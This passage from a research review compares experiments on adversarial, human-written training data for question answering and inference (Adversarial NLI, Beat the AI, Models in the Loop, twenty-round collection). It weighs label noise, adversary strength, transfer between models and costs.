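Label noise is one likely reason, because writers' mistakes pile up among the apparent successes. Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong reference answer and *m* the share of valid questions that the model gets wrong. If the model never happens to agree with a wrong reference, the share of mistakes among the fooling questions is

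*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*m*).

With *e* at 5% and *m* at 20%, about 21% of the fooling questions have a wrong reference answer, compared with 5% of a random draw. If the model improves until *m* is also 5%, the 21% rises to 51%. These values are illustrative, but in Adversarial NLI's second round, other people failed to confirm about half of the examples that had seemed to fool the model. Kaushik and colleagues had only part of their data checked, so their fooling questions probably contain many more mistakes than their random draw.

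The fooling questions may also be too narrow. A model trained only on questions that another model got wrong has few plain questions to learn from and may never learn to answer those well. The random draw contains both kinds. Finally, BERT's training was unstable on datasets of this size, so a few bad runs could make one set look worse than it is. This makes the exact size of BERT's losses less reliable, but it doesn't explain why the differences mostly go in the same direction.

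In Adversarial NLI, confirmed model errors were far more useful than the same number of unverified examples. This seems to contradict Kaushik and colleagues' result, but the two studies made different comparisons. Nie and colleagues' unverified examples seem to be ones the model got right, so they were comparing examples that fooled the model with examples that didn't. Kaushik and colleagues compared examples that fooled the model with a mixture of both kinds, which can be better than either kind alone.

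The tests also differed. Adversarial NLI's test sets contain only confirmed model errors, which favors training on confirmed errors. In the later rounds, most of the unverified examples were ones RoBERTa could already handle, so it is unsurprising that they taught a model little about test examples that RoBERTa got wrong. This result doesn't show which examples would be more useful for ordinary questions.

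Nie and colleagues' confirmed errors were also much cleaner. At least two people had agreed with the writer about each one, and when a linguist later reviewed 500 development examples from each round, only 3% to 4% had an ambiguous text or a debatable label. So the two findings can both be true. Model errors may be valuable when other people have checked them and the test consists of similar errors, but a poor choice when many of them are really the writers' mistakes and the test is broader.

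Nie and colleagues suggest in their discussion that an adversarial example can be useful even if it never fooled the model. They point out that writers in the adversarial setting had a better incentive to do a good job. If that is right, the adversary model helps partly by motivating writers, and how often they fool it matters less.

### A second experiment with the opposite result

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues published another randomized comparison, *Models in the Loop*, later in 2021. They assigned workers at random to twenty settings, which shared a pool of about 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and collected 2,000 questions in each. Pay was equal, except that adversarial writers earned a bonus each time they were confirmed to have fooled the model. The model was an ELECTRA trained on SQuAD, the questions from *Beat the AI* and machine-written adversarial questions, which made it unusually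 hard to fool. Writers could submit questions that the model answered correctly, and three other people checked every question.

Two of the settings were plain ordinary collection and plain adversarial collection. The team trained a fresh ELECTRA model on each of the two datasets. The table gives F1:

| Test | Ordinary data | Adversarial data |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| Questions that had beaten BiDAF | 43.5 | 53.0 |
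| Questions that had beaten BERT | 28.3 | 34.2 |
| Questions that had beaten RoBERTa | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| MRQA, average of 12 datasets | 52.0 | 58.8 |

The gains on adversarial questions and the tiny loss on SQuAD are in line with earlier work, but the MRQA results in the last row are not. Training on adversarial data gave higher scores on all 12 MRQA datasets, although the difference was only 0.1 points on the SQuAD questions among the 12. On BioASQ, where Kaushik and colleagues' BERT had lost almost 12 points of exact match, this ELECTRA model gained more than 5 points of F1.

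Two datasets inflate the average gain from adversarial data. The gain was 15 points on DROP, which is itself adversarial, and 20 points on SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions. The SearchQA scores look unreliable because they ranged from 16.5 to 37.4 across the twenty settings, and the highest came from a setting without an adversary model. Excluding both datasets lowers the average gain from 6.8 points to 4.7, which is still a clear advantage. The gains on biomedical questions, school exams and textbook questions were 5 to 10 points.

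A single pair of datasets could differ by luck, and Bartolo and colleagues give each score without a margin of error. But their other settings provide three more pairs, in which a text generator suggested questions that the writers could use, change or ignore. The two datasets in each pair used the same generator and the same rule for choosing its suggestions, and differed only in whether the writers were trying to beat the ELECTRA model. In the table, a question counts as fooling the model only if other people confirmed that it was valid.

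| Suggestions shown to writers | Fooled the model: ordinary | Fooled the model: adversarial | MRQA average F1: ordinary | MRQA average F1: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63% | 1.86% | 52.0 | 58.8 |
| Those the generator rated most likely | 0.62% | 2.25% | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Those the model answered worst | 4.02% | 4.66% | 54.3 | 55.0 |
| Those the model was least sure about | 2.77% | 2.41% | 53.2 | 58.4 |

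Adversarial data did better in all four pairs, by between 0.7 and 6.8 points. Each of the sixteen settings with an adversary model had a higher average than any of the four without one. The direction of the result is therefore unlikely to be due to luck, though the size of the effect remains uncertain.

In two of the table's comparisons, the writers who fooled the model more often produced worse training data. In the last pair, writers who were trying to fool the model did so slightly less often than writers who weren't, but the model trained on their questions scored 5 points higher. Ordinary writers in the third row produced more than twice as many questions that fooled the model as the adversarial writers in the first row, but the model trained on their data scored 4.5 points lower.

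Bartolo and colleagues treat a high rate of confirmed model errors as a sign of good training data, but their own out-of-domain results don't support this very well. Of the sixteen adversarial settings, the one with the lowest rate, 1.86%, had the highest average score on MRQA. The one with the highest rate, 9.53%, averaged 55.5, more than 3 points lower. A higher rate therefore didn't guarantee better data, but these results don't show that fooling the model does harm, because the settings also differed in what the generator suggested.

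A rate of 1.86% means about 37 fooling questions in a set of 2,000, which seems too few to raise the average on 12 datasets by almost 7 points. More likely, trying to beat the model also changed the other 98% of the questions. Writers may have avoided copying the passage's wording, for example, or thought harder about what would make a question difficult. If so, a bonus for difficult questions might have much of the same effect without a model to beat. Neither experiment included a group that would test this.

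Adversarial questions also took only slightly longer to write, with a median of 61.5 seconds against 57.2 for ordinary ones. But few of them succeeded, and the team put the median time for each confirmed success at 4,863 seconds, or about 81 minutes. A project that kept only the successes against such a strong model would discard almost everything its writers produced, and on this evidence much of that material would have been useful.

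### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differ in many ways, and nobody has varied these one at a time. The most likely cause of their different results is which questions were kept. Bartolo and colleagues kept every valid question, including the great majority that the model answered correctly. Kaushik and colleagues' fooling sets contain only questions that appeared to fool the model. At Bartolo and colleagues' fooling rate of 1.86%, collecting 11,000 such questions would take almost 600,000 attempts, so the question writers in Kaushik and colleagues' earlier study must have found their models much easier to fool.

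*Beat the AI* fits this explanation. Bartolo and colleagues trained models only on questions that an adversary model had answered incorrectly, and performance on ordinary questions got gradually worse as the adversary got stronger. The 2021 experiment used a stronger adversary than any of those, but models trained on its adversarial data lost less than a point on SQuAD's ordinary questions, which suggests that the adversary's strength alone did not cause the decline. A strong adversary may do harm mainly when researchers discard every question it answers correctly, because the remaining questions are a small and unusual part of what people wrote.

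However, this can be the whole explanation only if Kaushik and colleagues' random draw also matches or beats ordinary data out of domain. The random draw, their closest equivalent to the later study's adversarial data, did better than the fooling questions, which narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

The later study's more thorough checking is another possible explanation. Three people looked at each question, and the team removed the work of anyone whose questions were valid less than 80% of the time. This should matter more for adversarial data, where mistakes are harder to tell from successes. Removing writers also weakens the randomization a little. Of the 1,931 people who took part in writing or checking, 1,559 contributed to the final datasets. If adversarial writing drove away or disqualified more of the weaker writers, the two groups would no longer be comparable, and part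 of the adversarial data's advantage would come from better writers.

The choice of model may also have helped adversarial data. In the later study, the team used ELECTRA both as the adversary and as the model they trained afterwards. Questions written to exploit ELECTRA's weaknesses may be especially useful for training another ELECTRA. Kaushik and colleagues also trained models of a different type from the adversary. That is a harder and more useful test, because a dataset usually stays in use longer than the model that helped to create it.

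Dataset size is a less convincing explanation. Bartolo and colleagues say that adversarial data has a larger advantage when datasets are small, and 2,000 questions is very few. But when Wallace and colleagues collected inference data over 20 rounds, ordinary data did better for the first four, when the datasets were roughly this size, and adversarial data overtook it only later. The two studies used different tasks, so the effect of size may depend on the task, but these results don't give a general rule that would reconcile the experiments.

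As in the first experiment, mixing in older data shrank the difference. When the team added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each set, the adversarial advantage on MRQA fell from 6.8 points to 4.0, and the small loss on SQuAD became a small gain (89.3 against 88.9). Adding ordinary questions therefore seems to remove the main drawback of adversarial data while keeping more than half of its out-of-domain benefit, at least in the one experiment that found such a benefit.

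The first experiment is good evidence against training only on a large set of questions that fooled a model when only some of them have been checked. It is weaker evidence against asking people to write adversarially at all. The second experiment supports asking them to do so and keeping all the valid questions, but it rests on small datasets and one type of model.

### What the experiments leave out

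Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round against fixed models, so their writers never had to look for the weaknesses that would remain after retraining. Wallace and colleagues suggest this may explain the poor results outside adversarial tests. The second experiment didn't retrain its adversary between rounds either, though that model had already been trained on earlier adversarial data.

The first study's short passages are another limitation. A short passage contains few people, dates and places to confuse, and gives writers little chance to ask about facts several paragraphs apart. Writers who want to fool a model may therefore have to rely on odd phrasing or calculations. With longer documents, they might write harder questions that are also more natural, which could make the data more useful, but neither study tested this.

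Both experiments also used models released between 2018 and 2020, which had to learn the task from thousands of examples. A current language model can answer most such questions without special training, so training it on thousands of examples might make little difference, whether or not they were collected adversarially. A search for replications with models from 2025 and 2026 found none.

The only newer comparison the search found is from robotics, and "adversarial" has a different meaning there. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Collection*, recorded people steering a robot arm to pick up fruit and put it on a plate. In the adversarial version, a second person interfered during the task, for example by moving the fruit just before the robot could grasp it or by naming a different plate. The operator had to adapt, so each recording also showed how to recover from a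 problem.

The team trained the same robot model separately on 120 ordinary demonstrations (90,000 video frames) and 80 adversarial ones (96,000 frames). Across tests with and without interference, the average success rate was 24% with ordinary data and 89% with adversarial data. With a fifth of the adversarial data, the success rate was 65%.

These differences are very large, but the ordinary demonstrations had kept the fruit near the center of a table of fixed height. On a table of normal height with the fruit in its usual place, the robot trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 80% to 100% of attempts, depending on the step. It failed every time the fruit was elsewhere on the table. The comparison therefore can't separate the value of an adversary from the value of putting the fruit in more places, which an operator could do alone between recordings. Huang and colleagues also don't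 report assigning operators at random, and the second person was trying to disturb a human operator rather than fool a model. Their result is good evidence for varying the training data, but it doesn't help to decide between the two question-answering experiments.

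## How much does the result depend on the model used during collection?

The choice of adversary model has little effect on how well other models learn to answer adversarial questions, but more on how well they answer ordinary ones. The main evidence is *Beat the AI*, in which Bartolo and colleagues repeated one collection procedure with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa as adversaries. Writers produced 12,000 questions against each model, 10,000 for training and 1,000 each for development and testing. The three sets, together known as AdversarialQA, cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question.

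| Adversary | Its F1 on SQuAD | Attempts that beat it | Questions another person could answer | Human F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 88.0% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 85.4% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 82.6% | 73.7 |

The fourth column gives the share of development and test questions for which at least one of three checkers matched the writer's answer. Human F1 is the score of one randomly chosen checker on the test questions that passed this check. RoBERTa did very well on SQuAD, but writers still beat it in 44% of their attempts. Questions written against stronger adversaries were also harder for people, so some of the added difficulty isn't specific to models.

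### How much of the difficulty is chance

By design, each model used during collection has an exact match of zero on the questions that beat it. Bartolo and colleagues trained each model ten more times on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples. On the development questions that had beaten their original, the new copies averaged an exact match of 19.7% for BERT, 15.7% for RoBERTa and 10.7% for BiDAF.

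The reason is a selection effect. Suppose half of all BERT copies would answer a certain question correctly. The question enters the dataset only if the copy used during collection gets it wrong, but a new copy still has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A dataset of one copy's failures therefore contains many questions that this copy got wrong by chance.

People scored 59.2% exact match on the same questions that beat BERT, so retraining alone closed a third of the gap between BERT and people. For BiDAF, it closed only about a sixth of the gap, which suggests that more of BiDAF's failures are common to that type of model and fewer are specific to one trained copy.

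A model that initially scores zero on a test will seem to improve after any retraining, even on the old data. The fair way to measure the benefit of adversarial training data is to compare a model trained on it with a new copy trained on the same number of ordinary questions.

### What a weak adversary can teach a stronger model

Bartolo and colleagues trained new models on either 10,000 SQuAD questions or 10,000 questions from one of the adversarial sets. The SQuAD questions came from the same passages as the adversarial ones. The table gives RoBERTa's F1, averaged over ten runs.

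| Training data | SQuAD | Natural Questions | Questions that beat BiDAF | Questions that beat BERT | Questions that beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SQuAD) | 82.8 | 62.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

On the questions that RoBERTa had answered incorrectly, training on questions written to fool RoBERTa raised the score by 18.9 points, and training on questions written to fool the much weaker BiDAF raised it by 17.8. The difference is smaller than the usual variation between runs. The pattern was the same for BERT, whose best score on the questions it had answered incorrectly came from training on the BiDAF set (48.8, compared with 47.9 for the BERT set), though that difference is also within the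 usual variation.

So a dataset can remain useful for training after its adversary is out of date. One likely reason is that all three adversaries were trained on SQuAD and so shared its gaps. A writer who fools BiDAF by rewording a question has found something that SQuAD rarely covers, and RoBERTa was trained on the same questions. If so, the result might not hold for two models with very different training data, which this experiment didn't include.

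The dataset still partly reflects the weaknesses of the model used to collect it. For example, BiDAF seems to be especially bad at comparisons, which were more common among the questions written against it. This may be why training on the BiDAF set gave the best results on DROP, where many questions require comparisons. RoBERTa scored 55.4 on DROP after training on that set and 51.2 after training on the set written against RoBERTa.

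### What a strong adversary costs

RoBERTa's score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by 2.8 points when it trained on the BiDAF set instead of ordinary data, and by 10.7 points when it trained on the RoBERTa set. BERT's score fell by almost the same amounts, 2.1 and 11.0 points.

Scores on Natural Questions, the set of real Google searches, show the same decline from one adversary to the next, but from a higher starting point. When trained on the BiDAF set, RoBERTa scored 4.1 points higher than with ordinary training data, and BERT scored 1.6 points higher. With the RoBERTa set, RoBERTa scored 1.2 points lower than with ordinary data, and BERT 5.8 points lower. RoBERTa's score with ordinary data varied by about 3 points between runs, so its differences are uncertain. Still, whether adversarial data helps or hurts on this out-of-domain test seems to depend on the adversary, so an experiment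 with only one adversary could have found either result.

Bartolo and colleagues think that questions differ more from ordinary ones when the model used during collection is stronger, because fewer ordinary questions beat it. They also suggest that BERT and RoBERTa may not have been good enough to learn from questions designed to beat them, in which case a better model would lose less performance.

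Label noise is a third possibility. The share of questions that no checker could answer rose from 12% with BiDAF to 17% with RoBERTa, and the training sets still included them. Some were probably valid but difficult, and a five-point increase seems too small to explain most of RoBERTa's decline on SQuAD.

Adding ordinary data removes the loss. When Bartolo and colleagues combined each adversarial set with all 87,599 SQuAD training questions, RoBERTa scored between 86.5 and 86.7 on SQuAD, up from 86.3 with SQuAD alone. BERT also did slightly better with the adversarial questions added. The data collected with RoBERTa, the strongest model used in collection, was now the most useful for the hardest test, which consisted of questions RoBERTa had answered incorrectly during collection. On that test, RoBERTa scored 26.7 after training on SQuAD alone, 42.4 with the BiDAF set added and 45.9 with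 the RoBERTa set added.

A weak adversary is therefore safer if the new questions will be the only training data. A developer who already has a large ordinary dataset can use a strong adversary and gain a few points on hard questions. The reported results for mixing ordinary and adversarial data cover only SQuAD and the three adversarial sets, so they don't show whether the ordinary data also prevents the decline on Natural Questions.

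### Why BiDAF learned so little

BiDAF did not learn to answer the kind of questions it had failed on during collection. After training on 10,000 of them, it scored 11.6 F1 on similar test questions, compared with 15.7 after training on ordinary ones. Its SQuAD score dropped from 54.3 to 20.9. The adversarial questions were still learnable, since BERT scored 61.1 on the same adversarial test after training on the same data.

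The main difference is probably pretraining. BERT and RoBERTa had already learned a great deal about language from large amounts of text. BiDAF had no such pretraining and had to learn how questions relate to passages almost entirely from the training set. 10,000 ordinary questions weren't enough for that, since training on the full SQuAD set raised its score from 54.3 to 70.1. The adversarial questions were worse for training a model from scratch, because the passage rarely stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question.

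Two other results fit this explanation. When BiDAF could learn the basics from the full SQuAD set, it learned something from the adversarial questions too. Adding the RoBERTa set raised its score on questions that had beaten RoBERTa from 16.8 to 25.0. Its score on DROP also rose from 8.6 after ordinary training to 22.9 after training on the RoBERTa set alone. But even with SQuAD and all three adversarial sets together, BiDAF scored only 27.0 on the questions that had beaten it, while RoBERTa scored 74.1. Bartolo and colleagues conclude that BiDAF is inherently limited in what it can learn from such data.

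### The same problem in active learning

Researchers working on active learning had already encountered the problem of data that depends on one model. In active learning, a model selects which unlabeled texts people should label next, usually those for which its predictions are least certain. Nobody writes new examples or tries to fool the model, but the resulting dataset still reflects what was difficult for that model. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) quotes a warning from Burr Settles's 2009 survey of the field that such a dataset may become less useful when researchers switch to a new type of model.

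Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether training examples chosen by one model help another. They used a support vector machine, a convolutional network and an LSTM (a recurrent network) as text classifiers. They had each model choose examples from four datasets, then trained the other two on those examples. The chosen examples beat the same number of random ones in 37.5% of these transfers, compared with 60.9% of cases where a model trained on its own choices. On film reviews, for example, an LSTM scored 67.2% with random examples and 65.1% with examples chosen by the support vector machine.

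The results were better for finding names of people, places and organizations in text, where chosen data consistently beat random data even when used to train a different model from the one that chose it. But the 2022 paper *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* found, on a dataset of the same kind, that neither BERT nor ELECTRA, two models of similar size and ability, could replace the other for choosing examples.

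Chosen data mostly transfers better between pretrained models. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) used data chosen by one model to train another, testing 72 such transfers between BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on four text classification datasets. The chosen data was significantly worse than random data in 17 transfers and better in 40. Most of the failures came early in labeling. With the first 500 labels left out, 5 transfers were worse and 56 were better.

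The rule for choosing examples mattered more than the model that applied it. Picking only the examples with the most uncertain answers did worse than random selection in 11 of 24 transfers between models. A rule that also favored variety did worse in only 2. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that the first rule tends to pick many similar examples at once, so two models using it can start with quite different examples.

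*Beat the AI* reports similar results. Data transferred easily between BERT and RoBERTa, which resemble each other, and the one failure involved an older type of model, BiDAF. But the newer models learned successfully from data collected with BiDAF, whereas Lowell and colleagues found that transfers often failed in both directions. The difference may be that people wrote the questions in *Beat the AI*. A question written to beat BiDAF still has to make sense to other people, so it is more likely to be hard for other models too than an example selected only because it confuses one classifier.

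### Do large language models fail on the same questions?

There is fairly strong evidence that current models share failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, across 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

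One model's failures can help predict another's. *FailureScope* (2026) predicted the failures of held-out models using the most similar of the remaining models. Given one task that the held-out model failed and one that it passed, the method would rate the failed task as the more likely failure about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A related method did very well on six commercial models but no better than chance on Yi-34B, an older open model with less test data.

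How much models' mistakes overlap depends on the task. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) built filters that detect one model's typical mistakes and then applied them to other models. The filters worked well on other models' summaries that must not reveal names, because nearly all the models leaked names in similar ways. For descriptions of molecules, each model made its own kind of mistake, so the filters transferred badly.

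Most of these questions came from ordinary benchmarks. Questions written against one particular model could be more specific to it, as the retraining test showed for BERT, but there is less evidence on those. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) found that trivia questions written with a model in the loop stumped both neural networks and search-based systems. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) had trivia writers work against small models such as DistilBERT and T5, then estimated how likely skilled people and the better models from a set of ten, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3, were to answer correctly. People were still ahead by 17 percentage points, but on the questions from *Trick Me If You Can* their lead had shrunk to 9.

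Weak adversaries can therefore help produce questions that are difficult for much stronger models, at least for a time. But Sung and colleagues had no comparison group of writers working without an adversary, and expert trivia writers might have produced equally difficult questions without one. Editors and players also removed more than half of the original 399 questions, so some of the difficulty came from careful selection.

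Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used edits from Wikipedia's history instead of human adversaries. They searched for edited passages on which BERT and similar models got SQuAD questions wrong, then gave the same passages to newer models. GPT-4o answered 93.2% of the questions correctly with the original passages and 85.9% with the edited ones, so it shared only a small part of the older models' failures. Some of that drop may come from bad questions, since people judged 14% of a similar sample of failures invalid. *AdversaBench* (2026) reports that many machine-written prompts that defeated a small Llama model also defeated one about eight times larger, but it tested only 15 prompts.

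No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the *Beat the AI* comparison with such examples to test whether they also teach other large models. Some indirect evidence suggests that a small model can help predict what a larger one will learn. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) trained models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on the same varied collections of text. Changing the training data usually affected both similarly, but how similarly depended on the test and the size of the smaller model.

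One model's help can also be less effective when both models fail the same case. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), advice drawn from one model's reasoning fixed 47.3% of the cases that only the second model had failed, but 21.3% of those that both had failed. Human-written adversarial examples partly avoid this problem because a person supplies the right answer.

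Developers now often choose training problems by how frequently a model solves them, which raises the same question of which model's failures to use. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) selected its coding data using the success rates of other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) used the success rate of the model it was about to train, and dropped problems that the model solved too often or never solved. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by comparing its better attempts with its worse ones, so it learns nothing from a problem it always fails. *Beat the AI*, by contrast, kept only questions its model got wrong, which was possible because each question came with its answer.

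Concentrating on hard examples can also have drawbacks in reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared training a model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty with training it mainly on hard ones. The hard problems raised its scores on two difficult mathematics competitions by about 6 points but risked making it worse at easier tasks in other subjects. The paper recommends a more balanced mix of difficulties or adding data from those subjects, which is similar to adding SQuAD back in.

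### Using several adversaries

Bartolo and colleagues propose collecting data with an ensemble of several models at once, so that the data depends less on one trained copy. The effect depends on the rule for accepting examples. Adversarial NLI's second round used randomly picked RoBERTa models, but each example had to fool only one of them. A stricter rule would accept an example only if it fooled them all.

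The retraining test gives a rough estimate of the stricter rule's effect. A second copy of BERT answered 19.7% of the BERT-beating questions exactly right, so the rule would have rejected at least that many. But most questions with a wrong reference answer would also have beaten the second copy and stayed in the dataset. If the 14.6% of questions that no checker could answer were all mistakes, their share of an unchecked set would rise to about 18%. That increase is modest enough to accept for removing the luckiest successes, but it grows with each model added.

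Copies of the same model also share most of their weaknesses. Lowell and colleagues trained ten models of one type on different samples of the data and chose the examples on which the models disagreed most. Training a different type of model on those examples gave no consistent improvement.

Different models would add more variety, though perhaps less than their number suggests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%.

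If a dataset accepted only questions that the models' majority vote got wrong, about 16% of the legal questions would qualify. Only 1.6% would qualify if all 15 models had to get them wrong, and those are the questions where a mistake in the answer key is most likely. Because models share errors, questions written against one model are more likely to be hard for others, but using a second or third model during collection adds less.

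A simpler option is to collect separate datasets against different models and combine them, so that no question has to fool every model. When Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, it scored 52.7 on the questions that RoBERTa had answered wrongly during collection, compared with 45.9 for the best single set. It scored 86.9 on SQuAD, so performance on ordinary questions again did not drop. But the combined data had three times as many adversarial questions as each single set. Without a set of 30,000 questions written against one model, we can't tell how much of the gain came from variety and how much from size.

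## Do many rounds of collection change the result?

After enough rounds, adversarial data can produce better models than ordinary data, at least on the texts that the writers worked with. In the only long comparison with human writers, ordinary data produced better models at first and adversarial data did later, but neither kind helped on other texts. In a mathematical analysis of repeated collection, improvement is guaranteed only for the first three rounds.

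### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Earlier projects ran for one to four rounds. Wallace and colleagues suspected that more were needed, because writers find only a few weaknesses in each round and might need many rounds to cover most of a task. They couldn't run a full-sized project for years, so they collected inference examples about only ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books. With so few texts, a model could improve noticeably from one round to the next.

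The paragraphs include an account of yellow fever experiments, a battle between Bonaparte and the Austrians, and a story about a badly made squirrel cage. Writers produced hypotheses that a paragraph either definitely supports or does not definitely support. The second category combines the usual "neutral" and "contradiction" labels, which people often find hard to tell apart.

The team ran three versions of the project side by side:

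- In the ordinary version, writers saw no model.
- In the fixed-model version, they tried to fool a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, which stayed the same throughout.
- In the updated-model version, they started with the same RoBERTa, but the team trained it further after every round on all the examples this version had produced.

Each version collected 550 hypotheses per round, 55 for each paragraph, and a round took about a day. A worker wrote ten hypotheses about one paragraph. In the two adversarial versions, the worker saw the model's answer after each hypothesis and earned a bonus for each one that fooled the model and passed a later check. In that check, three other people labeled the hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. If they disagreed, two more people labeled it, and the team kept it only if four of the five agreed. Valid examples stayed in the dataset whether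 or not they had fooled the model.

One paragraph mentions that Michael Faraday's father was the third of ten children and married Margaret Hastwell. In the last round, one writer in the ordinary version wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret. A writer working against the updated model wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts, and the model judged that statement incorrectly.

For the test, three of the paper's authors and five other researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs, without a model to fool. Fifteen workers labeled each hypothesis, and the team removed the 21 that too many workers got wrong. On the rest, people were right 93.2% of the time.

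### Ordinary data leads, then falls behind

For the first four rounds, or about 2,200 hypotheses, ordinary data produced the most accurate model. Its accuracy then leveled off, while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the updated-model data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The best such model reached 84.4% accuracy, which implies roughly 79% for ordinary data. The model trained on the fixed-model data fell between the two, and the differences among all three were statistically significant.

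The fixed-model data also overtook the ordinary data, so part of the late advantage must come from having more adversarial examples rather than from retraining the adversary. Wallace and colleagues suggest that varied, difficult examples are hard to learn from when there are few of them and more useful once there are many.

Over the 20 rounds, writers fooled the updated model less and less often, presumably because old tricks stopped working, while they fooled the fixed model at a fairly constant rate. The examples written against the updated model were also more varied, and their sentences became more complex over time.

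| | Ordinary | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses written | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Kept after checking | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Workers | 115 | 104 | 121 |
| ALBERT's accuracy after training | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

The updated-model data gave the best results even though more of it failed the check, which left about 10% fewer examples than in the ordinary set. But each version ran only once, and the paper doesn't report assigning workers at random. The significance tests account for luck in which test examples a model gets right, but not for the chance that one version attracted better writers.

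The test may also favor adversarial data somewhat, because the experts who wrote it set out to make it challenging. For example, one hypothesis says that a piano's keys vibrate when the pianist strikes them, but the paragraph says that the strings vibrate. Someone trying to fool a model might write a sentence like that. The three versions ranked in the same order on a second test, made of examples held out from all three, but two thirds of those examples were adversarial too.

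The last row of the table gives results for a different model, ALBERT, trained on the finished datasets. ALBERT scored 69.1% before this training. Ordinary data raised its accuracy by 14 points and the updated-model data added less than 3 points more, so most of the benefit came from having any examples about these paragraphs. The updated-model data gave ALBERT about 16% fewer errors than ordinary data did, compared with 26% for RoBERTa, which suggests that some of the advantage was specific to the type of model the writers had faced.

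### When the extra cost pays off

Adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, because workers took longer to write and check them. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value in the long run, since further ordinary examples added little once accuracy had leveled off.

On this evidence, however, ordinary collection is the better choice for a small project, one that can afford no more than about 4,400 ordinary hypotheses for ten paragraphs. Four adversarial rounds cost as much as eight ordinary ones, and models trained on ordinary data still did better when both kinds had four rounds. With eight ordinary rounds, their lead would be at least as large unless the extra data did harm.

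### No gain on other texts

Wallace and colleagues also tried the final models on two tests with different texts. One was the part of MNLI whose genres don't appear in its training data. The other was HANS, which checks whether a model wrongly labels a hypothesis as supported because it shares words with the premise. On these tests, models from all three versions scored about the same as each other and as the starting model, which had trained on none of the new examples.

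So the 26% reduction in errors applies to new hypotheses about paragraphs the model had already seen in training. By the last round, it had trained on roughly 700 examples about each paragraph. It could have learned that Faraday's father had nine siblings without getting better at inferring family relationships in general. Kaushik and colleagues had found that adversarial data gave worse results on most outside tests, and Wallace and colleagues hoped that many rounds would overcome this. Wallace and colleagues' outside tests showed neither harm nor benefit from adversarial data.

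However, the experiment was a weak test of whether many rounds can improve performance on other texts. The starting model had already trained on more than 900,000 examples from SNLI and MNLI alone. Adding 7,000 examples about ten paragraphs was unlikely to change how it handled other texts, no matter who wrote the examples.

Wallace and colleagues argue that the same procedure with many more paragraphs could make models robust in general. That is plausible, but it would be a very large project. At 1,100 hypotheses per paragraph, a dataset the size of SNLI (570,000 examples) would cover only about 520 paragraphs. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between covering a few texts thoroughly and many texts thinly, and the experiment tested only the first option.

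### A mathematical model of repeated collection

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked whether repeated collection should keep producing better models even in principle. Their theory starts from a distribution *D* representing all the inputs that matter, each with a correct answer. The risk of a model *h* is the probability that it gets a random input from *D* wrong, so a risk of 0.1 means an error rate of 10%.

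Collection starts from ordinary data with distribution *D*₀. Each round then has three steps:

1. **Training.** Developers train a new model on the current data. It gets at most a share ε of that data wrong.
2. **Finding errors.** Writers return the model's error distribution, which is *D* restricted to the inputs that the model gets wrong.
3. **Mixing.** The next round's data consists of equal parts of *D*₀ and each error distribution found so far.

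At the end, the models from all rounds vote on each input. The theory is about the accuracy of this majority vote, not of the last model.

The second step assumes that writers can find every kind of error the model makes, in proportion to how often each occurs. Real writers find a small and uneven sample. Shirali and colleagues point out that the idealized assumption makes their negative results stronger, because if collection can stall with ideal writers, it can also stall with real ones.

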